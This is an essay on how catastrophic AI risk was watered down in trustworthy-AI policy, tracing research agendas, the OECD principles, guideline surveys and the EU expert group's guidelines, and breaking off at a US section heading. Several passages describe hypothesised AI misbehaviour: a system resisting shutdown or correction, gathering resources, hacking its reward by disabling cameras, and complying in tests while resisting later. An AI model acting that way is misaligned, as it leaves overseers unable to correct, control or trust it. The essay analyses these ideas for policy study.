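# How Catastrophic AI Risk Was Diluted in Trustworthy and Responsible AI Policy

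## Accident risk, reliability and the rise of trustworthy AI

Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that artificial intelligence causes harm on the scale of mass death or the collapse of essential systems. Its most extreme form is existential risk, meaning human extinction or permanent ruin. Trustworthy AI is a policy label for AI that has a set of properties, usually including safety, robustness, fairness, transparency, privacy and accountability. Responsible AI means nearly the same thing but puts more emphasis on the conduct of the people who build and use the system. From about 2018, governments and international bodies wrote these labels into guidelines, research plans, risk frameworks and eventually law.

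From about 2015, researchers who worried about catastrophe from AI began to describe it as an engineering problem, in which a system fails in a way its designers did not intend and better design, testing and oversight can make such failures rarer. This is the accident framing, and its vocabulary (robust, reliable, safe, assured, fail-safe) is reliability language. The same words then appeared in government texts, often with little about catastrophe. "Dilution" here means the loss of content about catastrophe from a text, a duty or a budget while the safety vocabulary stays. The term leaves open whether the loss was a mistake.

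This history covers six cases, from the EU guidelines of 2019 to the rules and institutes of 2026. Critics argue that reliability language invites safety-washing, which means gaining credit for reducing AI danger through words or work that do little to reduce it. Defenders reply that mild language preserved a clause or an office in government that others could build on later. Both arguments depend on what the original worry was and how researchers phrased it.

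### Catastrophe in engineering terms

In early January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a volunteer-run non-profit, held a conference on the future of AI in Puerto Rico. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign group that reported on the meeting, quoted the institute's purpose as "to mitigate existential risks to humanity". The institute's subsequent open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), is much milder. Its signatories wrote that AI research was progressing steadily, that its benefits could extend to ending disease and poverty, and that research should help to avoid "potential pitfalls". They called for robust and beneficial AI, which they explained as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The letter does not mention extinction or loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside human direction and people have no clear way to regain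 control.

The wording allowed a wide range of people to sign. *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, reported over 70 early signatories, and the total later passed 11,000. Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two of the best-known writers on AI as a threat to human survival, signed. So did Yann LeCun of Facebook and Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for AI, who both became known for dismissing that threat. Within days, Elon Musk, another signatory, announced a $10 million donation for research grants along the lines of the letter.

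The letter had an attachment, and the catastrophic content was there. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, divided robustness research into four areas:

- Verification: how to prove that a system meets its formal specification.
- Validity: how to make sure that a system which meets the specification does not behave badly anyway.
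- Security: how to keep unauthorised people from manipulating the system.
- Control: how people can keep meaningful control of the system once it is running.

Verification shows that an AI system meets its formal requirements, while validity means that a system meeting those requirements doesn't behave in unwanted ways. A proof about an AI system has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". Even if the proof is sound, the system can do harm because φ is false in the real world or ψ was the wrong thing to require. Russell and colleagues illustrate the second fault with a robot vacuum cleaner whose task is to clean up as much dirt as possible. If the robot can also empty its container, it will repeatedly dump the dirt and clean it up again. This meets the specification, but the designer should have specified a clean floor.

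Russell and colleagues then revisited the same four areas for systems that might surpass people at most cognitive tasks. In the section on control, they argued that a system that selects whichever actions best complete its task has a reason to avoid being switched off or given a new purpose, because either would stop it from continuing. They called a system without this tendency *corrigible* and considered research on corrigibility tractable. The section also covers systems that gather resources because resources help with almost any goal, and it quotes a Stanford study on superintelligent systems that "would threaten humanity". They did not say that any of this was likely. They compared the research to home insurance, which is worth buying whenever the chance of a fire is more than negligible.

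The attachment had two halves with the same headings, one covering self-driving cars and the other superintelligence. A ministry official could adopt the headings and the first half and ignore the second. Russell and colleagues probably had their own reasons for the measured tone, since they mention that others had called their agenda "anti-AI", a description they rejected.

A year later a group of researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley made the accident framing explicit. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, defined accidents in machine learning as "unintended and harmful behavior" that poor design can produce once a system is at work in the real world. They supported work on privacy, fairness and security but treated accidents as a separate class of problem. Their five research problems, each with an example from an imaginary office-cleaning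 robot, are as follows:

- Avoiding negative side effects: the robot should not knock over a vase because that is the quicker route.
- Avoiding reward hacking: a robot that earns reward for seeing no mess should not switch off its own cameras.
- Scalable oversight: the robot should treat a stray phone differently from a sweet wrapper, even though its owners can rarely check.
- Safe exploration: the robot may try out ways of mopping, but not with a wet mop in an electrical socket.
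- Robustness to distributional shift: habits from the office should not cause harm on a factory floor.

Amodei and colleagues chose such small examples because they thought accidents could be discussed productively without the extreme scenarios that public discussion had concentrated on, such as a superintelligent agent with a badly specified goal. They thought invoking those scenarios led to imprecise speculation. They also argued that the same technical problems would matter more as AI became more capable and took on more important functions in society. A machine in direct control of an industrial process could do harm that people might be unable to correct. On this view, work on preventing a broken vase is also work on preventing a catastrophe, because the underlying technical problem is the same.

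The accident framing depends heavily on that claim, but the paper itself gives a reason for some caution about it. Its discussion of side effects shows that a sound engineering measure can fail to reflect the size of a harm. One proposal for limiting side effects is to penalise a robot for having too much influence over its surroundings. An existing measure of influence, *empowerment*, counts in bits how many distinguishable outcomes an agent can bring about through its actions. Amodei and colleagues pointed out that an agent with a single button that cuts the power to a million houses scores at most one bit.

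### How trustworthy AI became the standard label

Russell, Amodei and their colleagues wrote mainly for other researchers. The governments and companies that began issuing AI principles soon afterwards had wider concerns, including biased decisions, loss of privacy and public distrust of the technology. They could choose from many labels, including *trustworthy*, *responsible*, *explainable*, *human-centred*, *safe* and *mindful* AI. *A Framework for Ethical AI at the United Nations* (2021) treats these labels as brand names for much the same principles. *Towards a Framework for Operationalizing the Specification of Trustworthy AI Requirements* (2025) distinguishes *ethical AI*, which emphasises values such as justice, from *responsible AI*, which emphasises accountability, and identifies *trustworthy AI* as the term that gained prominence in policy and regulation.

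The word "trustworthy" gained that position quickly. In April 2019 the European Commission's expert group published ethics guidelines with the word in their title. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity in the European AI Act* (2026) still describes them as the backbone of the approach to trustworthiness in EU law. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries, followed in May with the first intergovernmental standard on AI. Forty-two countries adopted it, according to AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD principles on artificial intelligence* (2019), and in June G20 leaders welcomed a set of principles drawn from it. By December 2020 the word was in the title of a US executive order on the use of AI by federal agencies.

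The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) is a short, representative example of trustworthy AI policy. Its five principles cover inclusive growth and well-being; fairness and human-centred values; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. Catastrophic risk would most naturally fall under the fourth, which calls for AI systems to function appropriately in normal use, foreseeable use or misuse, and other adverse conditions, without posing an "unreasonable safety risk". Developers and operators should keep records that let others trace what happened, and should manage risks throughout a system's life. The risks it names are privacy, digital security, safety and bias.

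In the preamble, the member governments described trustworthiness as a key factor in the spread and adoption of AI, and they hoped to turn it into "a competitive parameter in the global marketplace". Safety here is partly a means of getting people to use the technology. That is a reasonable aim for an economic organisation, but it is different from keeping control of a machine more capable than its makers.

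Set side by side, the research papers and the OECD text use the same words for overlapping but different things.

| Word | Russell and colleagues; Amodei and colleagues | OECD, text of 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | The system does what people want, and its designers can give some guarantee of this | The system functions appropriately in normal and adverse conditions |
| Safe | The system causes no accidents, including those that come from a wrongly specified goal | The system poses no unreasonable safety risk |
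| Secure | Outsiders cannot manipulate the system, and a very capable system may itself need containment | Digital security is one of several risks to manage |
| Human control | People can stop or change a running system even where its goal gives it a reason to avoid this | "Capacity for human determination" is a safeguard for rights and democratic values |

The right-hand column has no counterpart to the claims that AI may come to surpass people at most cognitive tasks, that a capable system may avoid shutdown or gather resources as a by-product of its goal, and that the result could threaten humanity. The nearest passage in the OECD text acknowledges that the implications of future AI "may be hard to foresee". The shared words are weak evidence that the OECD's experts borrowed from the researchers, because engineers and product-safety lawyers had written about robust and safe systems for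 decades. The overlap mattered because it let two groups agree on a sentence while meaning different things by it.

### One sentence, rewritten

The claim that "a highly capable system may resist correction" is based on the shutdown argument of Russell and colleagues. Nobody has to program the resistance, since it follows from competent pursuit of almost any task, and a more capable system would presumably be better at resisting.

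Suppose an official has to turn the sentence into a robustness requirement in the style of the OECD's fourth principle. A fair version would read, "AI systems should respond reliably to human commands to stop or change, in normal use, foreseeable misuse and other adverse conditions."

The official's version keeps much of the original sentence's meaning. It requires someone to build a stop function, which an inspector can test. It applies today and is better for cases like a warehouse robot with faulty brakes, whereas the original sentence is a forecast about machines that may not exist yet.

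But the rewritten requirement drops the words "highly capable", so it covers a lawnmower and the strongest model in the world alike, and it gives nobody the job of watching for the point at which the danger begins. In the original, the system works as designed and the design is the problem, as with the vacuum cleaner, whereas the rewritten version treats a failure to stop as a malfunction, and the natural remedy is to test for malfunctions. If a developer presses the stop button a thousand times in the laboratory and the system stops every time, that is strong evidence about brakes but much weaker evidence about a system that avoids shutdown because shutdown would defeat its goal. Such a system might well comply during a test and resist only when resistance would work. The official's sentence also leaves out how bad a failure might be and whether anyone would get a second try.

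The OECD later adopted something close to this sentence. Its fourth principle had no provision for stopping a system in 2019, but the OECD added one in May 2024, when it revised the text in response to technological and policy developments that included generative AI. According to the OECD's page for the principle, *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)*, mechanisms should exist, as appropriate, so that people can override, repair or safely decommission AI systems that "risk causing undue harm or exhibit undesired behaviour". Readers will recognise the shutdown argument in this wording only if they already know it, and will otherwise see an emergency stop.

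### What the surveys counted

Three surveys of AI ethics guidelines give a rough idea of how typical the OECD principles were. The first two cover documents issued up to 2019, well before chatbots made AI a daily concern of governments, and none of the three describes policy in 2026.

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, collected 84 documents, 88 per cent of them from after 2016, and grouped their contents under eleven principles. Transparency appeared in 73 documents, justice and fairness in 68, responsibility in 60 and privacy in 47. They placed safety under non-maleficence, the duty to do no harm, instead of making it a separate principle. Non-maleficence also covered security, protection and prevention, and appeared in 60 documents. The harms that documents specified were mainly discrimination, violation of privacy and bodily injury. Damage to infrastructure,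 the listed harm closest to a catastrophe, was among those mentioned less often.

None of the eleven principles concerns catastrophic risk, partly because the sorting scheme has only one broad heading for harm, which hides specific mentions of such risk. For example, the sample includes the *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), a list of 23 principles from a later Future of Life Institute conference. Principle 21 calls for planning and mitigation of AI risks, "especially catastrophic or existential risks", in proportion to their expected impact.

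*The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2020) examined 22 major guidelines for common themes and omissions. Privacy and fairness each appeared in 18, accountability in 17, and safety or cybersecurity in 16. Hagendorff reports that none discussed artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most intellectual tasks that people can do. This overstates the omission, because the sample includes the Asilomar principles and the OpenAI Charter, which is entirely about AGI. Hagendorff ignored isolated mentions in long documents but counted them in documents consisting only of brief mentions, such as the Asilomar list. It is safer to say that most guidelines left out catastrophe, while a few from organisations already worried about it included it.

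The 2019 preprint of Hagendorff's *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, which covered 21 guidelines, described the absence of existential threats as the "most striking" omission. In the published version, Hagendorff considered the omission justifiable because AGI was "purely speculative", but added that guidelines might still discuss it as a possible ground for banning some research. Hagendorff suggested that the guidelines left the topic out because most of them came from computer scientists, and fear of superintelligence was more common among people without technical experience. The 2015 agenda does not fit this explanation well, since its first author, Stuart Russell, co-wrote the standard textbook on AI.

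Hagendorff also observes that the topics that recur most often in guidelines are those for which technical fixes exist or seem within reach. Engineers can define measures for fairness, privacy, robustness and safety. If that is how topics got into guidelines, reliability was easier to include than the possibility that a capable system might resist correction, however important people thought that possibility was.

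The largest of the surveys, *Worldwide AI Ethics* (2022; journal version 2023) by Corrêa and colleagues, covers 200 documents. It found a burst of publication between 2017 and 2019, and found reliability, safety, security or trustworthiness in 78 per cent of the documents. It also classified the documents by time horizon: 47 per cent dealt with short-term matters, 52 per cent with both short-term and long-term ones, and about 2 per cent mainly with the long term. (The paper's discussion gives 1.5 per cent, which would be three documents.) The last two figures matter equally, because they show that the documents often discussed the long term but hardly ever made it their main subject. These figures measure attention to the long term, which is not necessarily attention to catastrophe.

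The surveys found safety, or something close to it, in roughly seven to eight of every ten guidelines. Their agreement is weaker than it looks, because the three categories differ and the samples overlap. The surveys also cover only finished documents, so they cannot show whether a document that omits catastrophe lost that content in drafting, which would be dilution, or never had it. A larger sample would not solve this problem. Distinguishing the two requires comparing versions and finding out who asked for what, so each case has to be examined separately with the same four questions. The OECD principles serve as a short trial.

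1. *What did the text contain about catastrophe before and after?* The 2019 principles had nothing on it, and the revision of 2024 added the override provision without the reasoning behind it. The OECD's account of the drafting mentions no earlier version with catastrophic content, so on this evidence the principles are a case of absence and not of dilution.

2. *Who wanted the change, and why?* A group of more than 50 experts from government, industry, trade unions, civil society and universities prepared the ground for the 2019 text. The 2024 changes came out of a five-year review, which found that the principles remained relevant but needed updating. Neither record attributes a particular sentence to a particular participant, which is common and makes this the hardest of the questions to answer.

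3. *What duty, money or staff was attached?* The principles are not legally binding. The OECD did commit itself to practical guidance, regular reports and a public observatory of AI policy, and in 2022 it set up a permanent working party on the subject.

4. *What happened later?* Five years on, governments reopened the principle on robustness and put in a provision for overriding and shutting down AI systems, in a place where the word "safety" had been standing since 2019.

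## The EU's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI, 2018–2019

The drafting of the EU guidelines is unusually well documented. The expert group published a complete draft four months before the final version of April 2019, and several participants later described the negotiations. In the draft, the group named self-improving AGI as a possible long-term danger and explained why. In the final version, it kept a paragraph on long-term concerns but moved the examples to a footnote and added that many people considered them unrealistic.

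### Fifty-two experts and nine months

In April 2018 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, published a strategy for AI that promised more investment, preparation for social and economic change, and an ethical and legal framework. To help with the framework, it set up the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (AI HLEG), which first met on 28 June. The Commission asked the group to write ethics guidelines for people who develop and use AI, and policy and investment recommendations for EU institutions and governments. The guidelines would be voluntary, because Commission expert groups cannot make binding rules.

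Nathalie Smuha, a lawyer, coordinated the group at the Commission. In *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, Smuha (2019) writes that the Commission selected 52 experts from 28 countries and gave them six months for a first draft and three more for a revision. Some members criticised the deadline. The group was larger than most Commission expert groups, and its rules of procedure called for adoption by consensus, with a vote only if consensus proved impossible. A member who disagreed could decline to sign and write a dissenting opinion instead.

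The choice of members was contentious too. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, belonged to the group and became its best-known critic. In *AI at the service of society*, his slides for a panel at the European Parliament, Metzinger (2019) counted 23 members from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society, with only four philosophers among them. In *No red lines*, a German press report that the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch published in English, Klöver and Fanta included lobbying associations and counted 26 industry members, half the group. They also noted that the group's chair, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, sat on the supervisory board of the software company SAP.

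Smuha defends the mix on practical grounds, arguing that the Commission wanted guidance engineers could apply and that companies would have to apply it. Smuha adds that the consensus rule prevented any single bloc from imposing its views on the rest. That is true, but such a rule can also let a determined bloc keep a sentence out of the text.

### How the red lines became concerns

The group had two separate arguments, one about whether to rule out certain present uses of AI and one about whether to mention long-term risks such as AGI. The two are easy to confuse because Metzinger was on the losing side of both.

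The group first argued over present uses of AI. Metzinger told Klöver and Fanta that the group had asked him and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, to define "red lines", things nobody in Europe should do with AI. The two held workshops and proposed several forbidden areas, including research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens by the state, automated identification of people by their faces, and AI systems that operate in disguise. Industry members then pressed to have the term "red lines" removed. Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC, another group member, said that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl had made sure it was. Bonefeld-Dahl headed DigitalEurope, a trade association whose members included Google, Facebook, Apple, Amazon and Microsoft.

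By the time the group published its draft in December 2018, the proposed red lines had become "critical concerns". Microsoft had no seat of its own in the group, but its head of EU government affairs, Cornelia Kutterer, commented publicly on the draft. She wrote that the group had "taken the right approach" in preferring concerns to red lines, according to *The Rules Governing AI Are Being Shaped by Tech Firms* (2021), a repost of a 2019 WIRED article. Bonefeld-Dahl told the magazine that the work had been balanced and not tilted towards industry.

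The evidence of industry influence here is fairly good. A philosopher and a consumer advocate gave matching accounts of who wanted the term removed, and a large company welcomed the result on the record. But companies did not all want the same thing, since one of the two people who wrote the red lines worked for a company.

One example of the change is citizen scoring, which a red line would have forbidden. In the section on critical concerns, the group instead wrote that large-scale scoring by public authorities endangers freedom and autonomy, and asked for transparent procedures and, ideally, a way to opt out where scoring stays within a limited domain. The editing was uneven, though, and a few pages earlier, under citizens' rights, the draft still had a flat prohibition stating that citizens "should never be subject to systematic scoring by government".

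Part of the idea also reached the final text. After the public consultation, the group added a passage on trade-offs between principles, which Smuha quotes. Under this passage, if members of a project can find no ethically acceptable trade-off, the AI system "should not proceed in that form". Metzinger acknowledged the passage in the slides, directly under the complaint that there were no longer any non-negotiable red lines. The passage is much weaker than a list of forbidden uses because it leaves the developer to decide whether an acceptable trade-off exists.

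### The long-term passage in the draft

The passage on long-term risk lasted longer than the red lines. AI HLEG's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018), published on 18 December, had a five-part section on critical concerns. The first four parts dealt with identification without consent, covert AI systems, citizen scoring and lethal autonomous weapons. The fifth, section 5.5, was titled "Potential longer-term concerns". In a note above it, the group said that the subsection had been "highly controversial", that members had not agreed on how far its contents raised concerns, and that they wanted the public's views. The group put a milder note of the same kind at the start of the whole section.

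In section 5.5, the group argued that current AI works only in particular domains and needs trained people to specify its targets, but that critical concerns can be identified over a longer period. These concerns are speculative by nature, and their probability may be very low by today's standards, but the harm in some cases could be very high. The group concluded that a risk-assessment approach requires keeping such concerns in view and spending resources on reducing uncertainty about them, including uncertainty about "black swans". A footnote defined a black swan as an event so rare that people may never have observed it, so that science cannot compute its probability. This reasoning is close to the comparison with home insurance that Russell and colleagues had made, except that it makes sense to pay for better estimates before paying for protection if nobody can estimate the probability.

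The group gave three examples, and explained each in a footnote:

- Artificial consciousness, or AI with subjective experience. The worry was that people might create large amounts of suffering in machines, and that some machines might then need rights. The group mentioned laboratories in France, Japan and the United States that were already pursuing machine consciousness.
- Artificial moral agents, which reach their own moral judgements and act on them. The worry was that responsibility would slip out of human hands and that human self-determination would suffer.
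- Unsupervised, recursively self-improving AGI, which develops a new and possibly more powerful generation of itself. The worry, in footnote 20, was that it "might lose alignment with human values" even if its designers had built those values in with care.

Only the example of self-improving AGI is about catastrophic risk in the usual sense, and even there the group did not say how bad the outcome could be or mention mass death, extinction or an AI system that people cannot switch off. In the shutdown argument in Russell and colleagues' research agenda, an AI system causes trouble because it holds on to its goal. In footnote 20, the concern is instead that the goal may not last, because nobody can guarantee that each new generation will inherit the values of the one before. Under both arguments, good behaviour in a test is limited evidence of how a system will behave later.

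Self-improvement was still a remote prospect in 2018, and the group wrote that all three examples seemed to belong to "the very distant future". By late 2026, AI systems wrote most of the code at the leading laboratories and did a growing share of their research, although people still directed that work.

Section 5.5 had no counterpart among the group's ten requirements for trustworthy AI, which included robustness, safety and human oversight. The human oversight requirement did reflect a little of the researchers' agenda. In it, the group wrote that more autonomous systems need more extensive testing and stricter governance, and that AI systems must "continue to behave as intended when feedback signals become sparser". This closely resembles the problem of scalable oversight from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, but the group did not explain why sparse feedback might become dangerous.

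### What the public told the group

The consultation ran until 1 February 2019 and drew over 500 comments, according to the European Commission's *Draft Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2018). Revision was easy on subjects where the comments agreed. For example, many people wanted ethics separated more clearly from law, so the group appointed a small legal task force to do this. But the comments on AGI and artificial moral agents contradicted each other. Smuha calls this the "most blatant" case of conflicting views and says it mirrored a similar split inside the group.

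The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that wanted Europe to adopt AI faster, made the bluntest objection. Its *Recommendations to the EU High Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) described the long-term concerns as "closer to science fiction than science" and asked the group to leave them out. It quoted the head of a robotics company, who thought a scientist was as likely to build Skynet, the hostile computer network in the *Terminator* films, as to build the space station by accident from Legos. If the group kept the section on these concerns, the Center wanted it to add another on unforeseeable long-term benefits.

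In its reply, the Center also opposed much else in the draft, including the requirement to tell people that they are dealing with a machine, the principle of explicability, the passage on autonomous weapons and the overall negative tone, which it thought would put off users and students. Its objection to section 5.5 therefore combined a judgement about what AI could become with a commercial worry that frightening language slows adoption. That worry would have applied even if the judgement was wrong.

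CEC European Managers, an association of managers' organisations, objected on different grounds. Its *CEC contribution to AI ethical guidelines* (2019) rejected a "techno-deterministic view" that would allow for artificial consciousness or give rights to technical objects, which it considered contrary to a human-centred approach and to humanistic, religious and evolutionary worldviews. This is an argument against the example of conscious machines, but it does not refute footnote 20, because an AGI without consciousness could still drift away from its designers' values.

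The Conference of European Churches took the subject more seriously. In its *Comments on draft ethics guidelines on AI* (2019), it wrote that the longer-term consequences of AI went beyond law and injustice and touched the nature of the human being, especially in questions of artificial consciousness and moral decisions. It asked for religions to be included in the discussion. Here too, the focus was more on what machines might become than on the destruction they might cause.

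In *CSER advice to EU High-Level Expert Group on AI*, Shahar Avin and Haydn Belfield of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk called the draft an important step forward and singled out robustness and safety as "particularly important requirements" in the group's list. The centre's summary of the advice, *Response to the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence's Draft* (2019), has headings on learning from cybersecurity, models of openness in research, a culture of responsibility, and technological and policy solutions. Only the letterhead showed that the summary came from an institute for the study of existential risk. The advice uses the accident framing, which was a sensible emphasis for anyone who expected the requirements to matter more than a disputed subsection.

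### The draft and the final text compared

The group met three more times after the consultation closed, the last on 18 and 19 March 2019, and published the final guidelines on 8 April. It cut the ten requirements to seven and merged robustness and safety into one requirement. In the draft, trustworthy AI had two components, one of which was robustness. The group kept robustness and split the other component in two, so that trustworthy AI now had to be lawful, ethical and robust. The revision thus kept the safety vocabulary. The long-term passage changed as follows.

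| | Draft, 18 December 2018 | Final text, 8 April 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Place in the document | Chapter I, on ethical purpose | A closing section, after the three chapters |
| Examples | In the main text: artificial consciousness, artificial moral agents, self-improving AGI | In footnote 76, which lists AGI without the self-improvement and adds superintelligence |
| Reason to worry about AGI | It might lose alignment with human values | None |
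| Disagreement | A note that the group did not agree | "Many others believe these to be unrealistic" |
| Request | Resources to reduce uncertainty about long-term risks | "Regular assessments" |

The most important thing the final text left out was the reason for concern. A reader of the draft could work out, with some effort, how a carefully designed AI system might end up with the wrong values. The final text mentions that some people worry about AGI but doesn't explain what worries them. The group also changed its account of the disagreement. In December it reported that it was divided, but in April it contrasted "some" who took the examples seriously with "many others" who did not, which encourages readers to dismiss the examples too.

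The change in the request is harder to judge. The group asked for research money in the draft and for repeated assessment in the final version. Repeated assessment is in one respect a larger commitment, because it has no end. But the group did not say who should carry out the assessments, how often, or how to use the results. It had not named a sum or a funder in the draft either.

This is a fairly pure case of dilution, since the content shrank between the two published texts while the words "robust" and "safe" stayed. The loss was small, because there was only one controversial subsection and a footnote to lose, in a voluntary document.

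What remained on long-term risks was a hint in a footnote and a paragraph in the main text, which made the general case for attention to unlikely, high-impact events and called for assessments. Some contemporaries overstated the loss. Klöver and Fanta wrote that the section on long-term risks had "disappeared completely", then wrote in the next paragraph that only the hint in the footnote remained. Metzinger wrote in a newspaper article that the guidelines "ignore long-term risks", according to extracts in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*. Another line from the same article, quoted in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (Häggström, 2019), is closer to the truth. In it, Metzinger says that the "genuine normative substance" on long-term risks had been destroyed.

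### Why the examples moved to a footnote

Metzinger blames industry influence. In slides dated 19 March 2019, the second day of the group's last meeting, he called the guidelines "strongly industry-dominated", short-sighted and thin on concrete recommendations, and listed AGI among the problems left unsolved. Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes on the risks of AI, shared his disappointment. Towards the end of the process, the two had worked together on passages for the guidelines, but the group did not use them. So at least one member was trying to strengthen the text while others were trying to cut it, and the published paragraph falls somewhere between those two aims.

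The most specific evidence about the long-term passage, however, points to academics rather than industry. Klöver and Fanta report that the members who threatened to withdraw if the concerns stayed in were the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi. They do not say who told them this, and they quote neither Dignum nor Floridi. They mention that Floridi had recently been willing to advise Google on its ethics board, but this is weak evidence of commercial sympathy. He was the lead author of the study from which the group had taken its ethical principles, and had as much of a stake as anyone in ethics guidelines that people would respect.

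Smuha's account, which names nobody, matches the report on the main point. On the most controversial subjects, including AGI, the dividing lines "often did not at all reflect the stakeholder groups". Members discussed AGI and artificial moral agents more than any other subject, and were still debating them in the last hour of the last meeting before adoption. According to Smuha, most members accepted that assessing long-term risks was important, but they disagreed about whether AGI and artificial moral agents posed such risks at all.

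The final text follows that division almost line by line. The part that most members accepted became the paragraph, and the part that split them became a footnote recording both opinions. A large group that needed consensus, had run out of time and faced a threat of resignations would be expected to produce this result, even without a commercial motive. The same process explains why robustness and safety were so prominent in the text. A manager, an engineer and a researcher worried about extinction could all agree to ask for robust AI, so the group didn't have to negotiate that request at the end of its last meeting.

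Smuha reports that every member signed and none used the right to write a dissenting opinion. A signature meant accepting the document as a whole but not necessarily agreeing with every statement in it, as the group noted on the first page. Metzinger signed and then attacked the guidelines in a national newspaper, though he also called them the best in the world on their subject.

The two main witnesses, Smuha and Metzinger, both had positions to defend. Smuha had coordinated the process and was answering its critics, while Metzinger had lost two arguments in it. Smuha also wrote only "often", so some industry members may have opposed the passage for commercial reasons, as the Center for Data Innovation did from outside. Without a record of who argued what, the most likely reading is that the red lines were removed mainly because of companies, and that the long-term passage shrank mainly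 because of a real disagreement among experts, including academics.

The group may have increased the opposition by putting self-improving AGI next to conscious machines and artificial moral agents, which tied a claim about control to two much older disputes about the nature of mind. People who found talk of machine suffering absurd, as the managers' association did, had a reason to reject the whole subsection. A section only about highly capable systems escaping human direction might have met less resistance, though the Center for Data Innovation would presumably have objected to that too.

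Reasonable people could also have wanted the passage removed because they feared it would distract from harms that were already happening, an argument that has grown since. AlgorithmWatch, which published the complaint about the removed section in 2019, later criticised such concerns itself. Its *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) objects that treating AGI as destiny puts it above democratic governance, planetary boundaries and corporate accountability.

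### Ethics-washing

The dispute helped to spread the term "ethics-washing", which appeared in the title of the newspaper article, *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*. Metzinger's slides define it as organising and cultivating ethical debates to delay, avoid or replace policy making or regulation. Metzinger did not coin the term, which Smuha traces to Ben Wagner's 2018 chapter *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation: From ethics-washing to ethics-shopping?* Metzinger's slides also define ethics-shopping as moving the development or use of AI to regions with lower ethical standards.

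Klöver and Fanta report Metzinger's view that when a company joins an ethical debate, the longer the debate lasts, the longer the company's business model stays free of legal limits. Metzinger also applied the term to politics, where governments may hold ethical discussions as a substitute for rules. The group's own legal recommendations were delayed when it interrupted work on them in November 2018, for fear of not finishing the guidelines in time.

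Smuha replies that critics should not blame the group for writing voluntary guidelines, because the Commission had asked for them. Many binding EU laws already applied to AI, and the group stated in the guidelines that it did not mean to replace or deter regulation. In its policy recommendations of June 2019, the group asked the EU to consider binding rules for the critical concerns and compulsory traceability, auditability and advance oversight for AI systems with a significant effect on human lives. Soon afterwards Ursula von der Leyen, the incoming Commission president, promised to propose legislation within 100 days of taking office.

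Critics who cared mainly about rights were not satisfied. In *Algorithmic accountability*, the digital rights organisation Access Now objected that the group relied on ethics to fill the gaps where law lags behind technology. The fear that ethics would replace law in the EU did not come true, because the AI Act followed. But the story of the red lines offers decent support for the charge that some companies hoped to use the process that way.

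The wish to postpone law explains much less about the long-term passage. A company trying to delay limits on facial recognition had little to fear from a voluntary call for research on self-improving AGI, and might even have found it a convenient distraction. The commercial reason to remove the passage was a different one, given by the Center for Data Innovation, that alarming language harms adoption.

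Metzinger also called "trustworthy AI" "conceptual nonsense", because only people can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. He argued that if an untrustworthy company or government gets hold of good, robust AI, it will behave unethically to greater effect. The group could answer the conceptual objection with a passage in its revised text, cited by Smuha, that extends trustworthiness to all the people and processes around an AI system throughout its life. The objection about robustness is harder to answer, because a reliable system does what its operator wants, and engineering cannot determine whether the operator should have it.

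### What came of the regular assessments

The follow-up to the guidelines was well organised, but it concerned the seven requirements. The guidelines' third chapter was a list of questions that an organisation could use to check its own AI system. According to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), a trial of this list ran from 26 June to 1 December 2019, with an open survey, in-depth interviews and continuing comments through an online forum. The European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020) reports that over 350 stakeholders took part. On 17 July 2020 the group presented the revised list, known as ALTAI, as a document and an online tool.

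ALTAI has the same seven headings: human agency and oversight, technical robustness and safety, privacy and data governance, transparency, diversity and fairness, societal and environmental well-being, and accountability. None is specifically for long-term risk, and the Commission's descriptions of the tool mention no questions about AGI or loss of control. The format would not have suited such questions. A hospital buying diagnostic software can check whether it has a fallback plan but cannot assess whether another organisation might build a self-improving system in twenty years. The "regular assessments" required an institution that could look at the whole field.

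ALTAI requires little of organisations, even for the risks it covers. Inside Privacy's *EU High-Level Working Group Publishes Self Assessment for Trustworthy AI* noted that the list was not mandatory, that organisations could add or ignore elements as they saw fit, and that companies had no scheme for demonstrating compliance.

The Commission's account of the follow-up includes the trial, the interviews and ALTAI, but no assessment of long-term risks. The expert group could not supply one after its term ended in June 2020, a date recorded in DataEthics.eu's *New Assessment List for Trustworthy AI*. Its relations with the Commission had cooled by then. When the Commission published its White Paper on AI in February 2020, Metzinger and Mark Coeckelbergh, another philosopher in the group, complained in Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* that the Commission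 had failed to listen to its own experts. The EU eventually returned to severe risks from the most capable AI models in the AI Act, which places legal duties on the companies that build them.

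## The US national AI research plans and the money behind them

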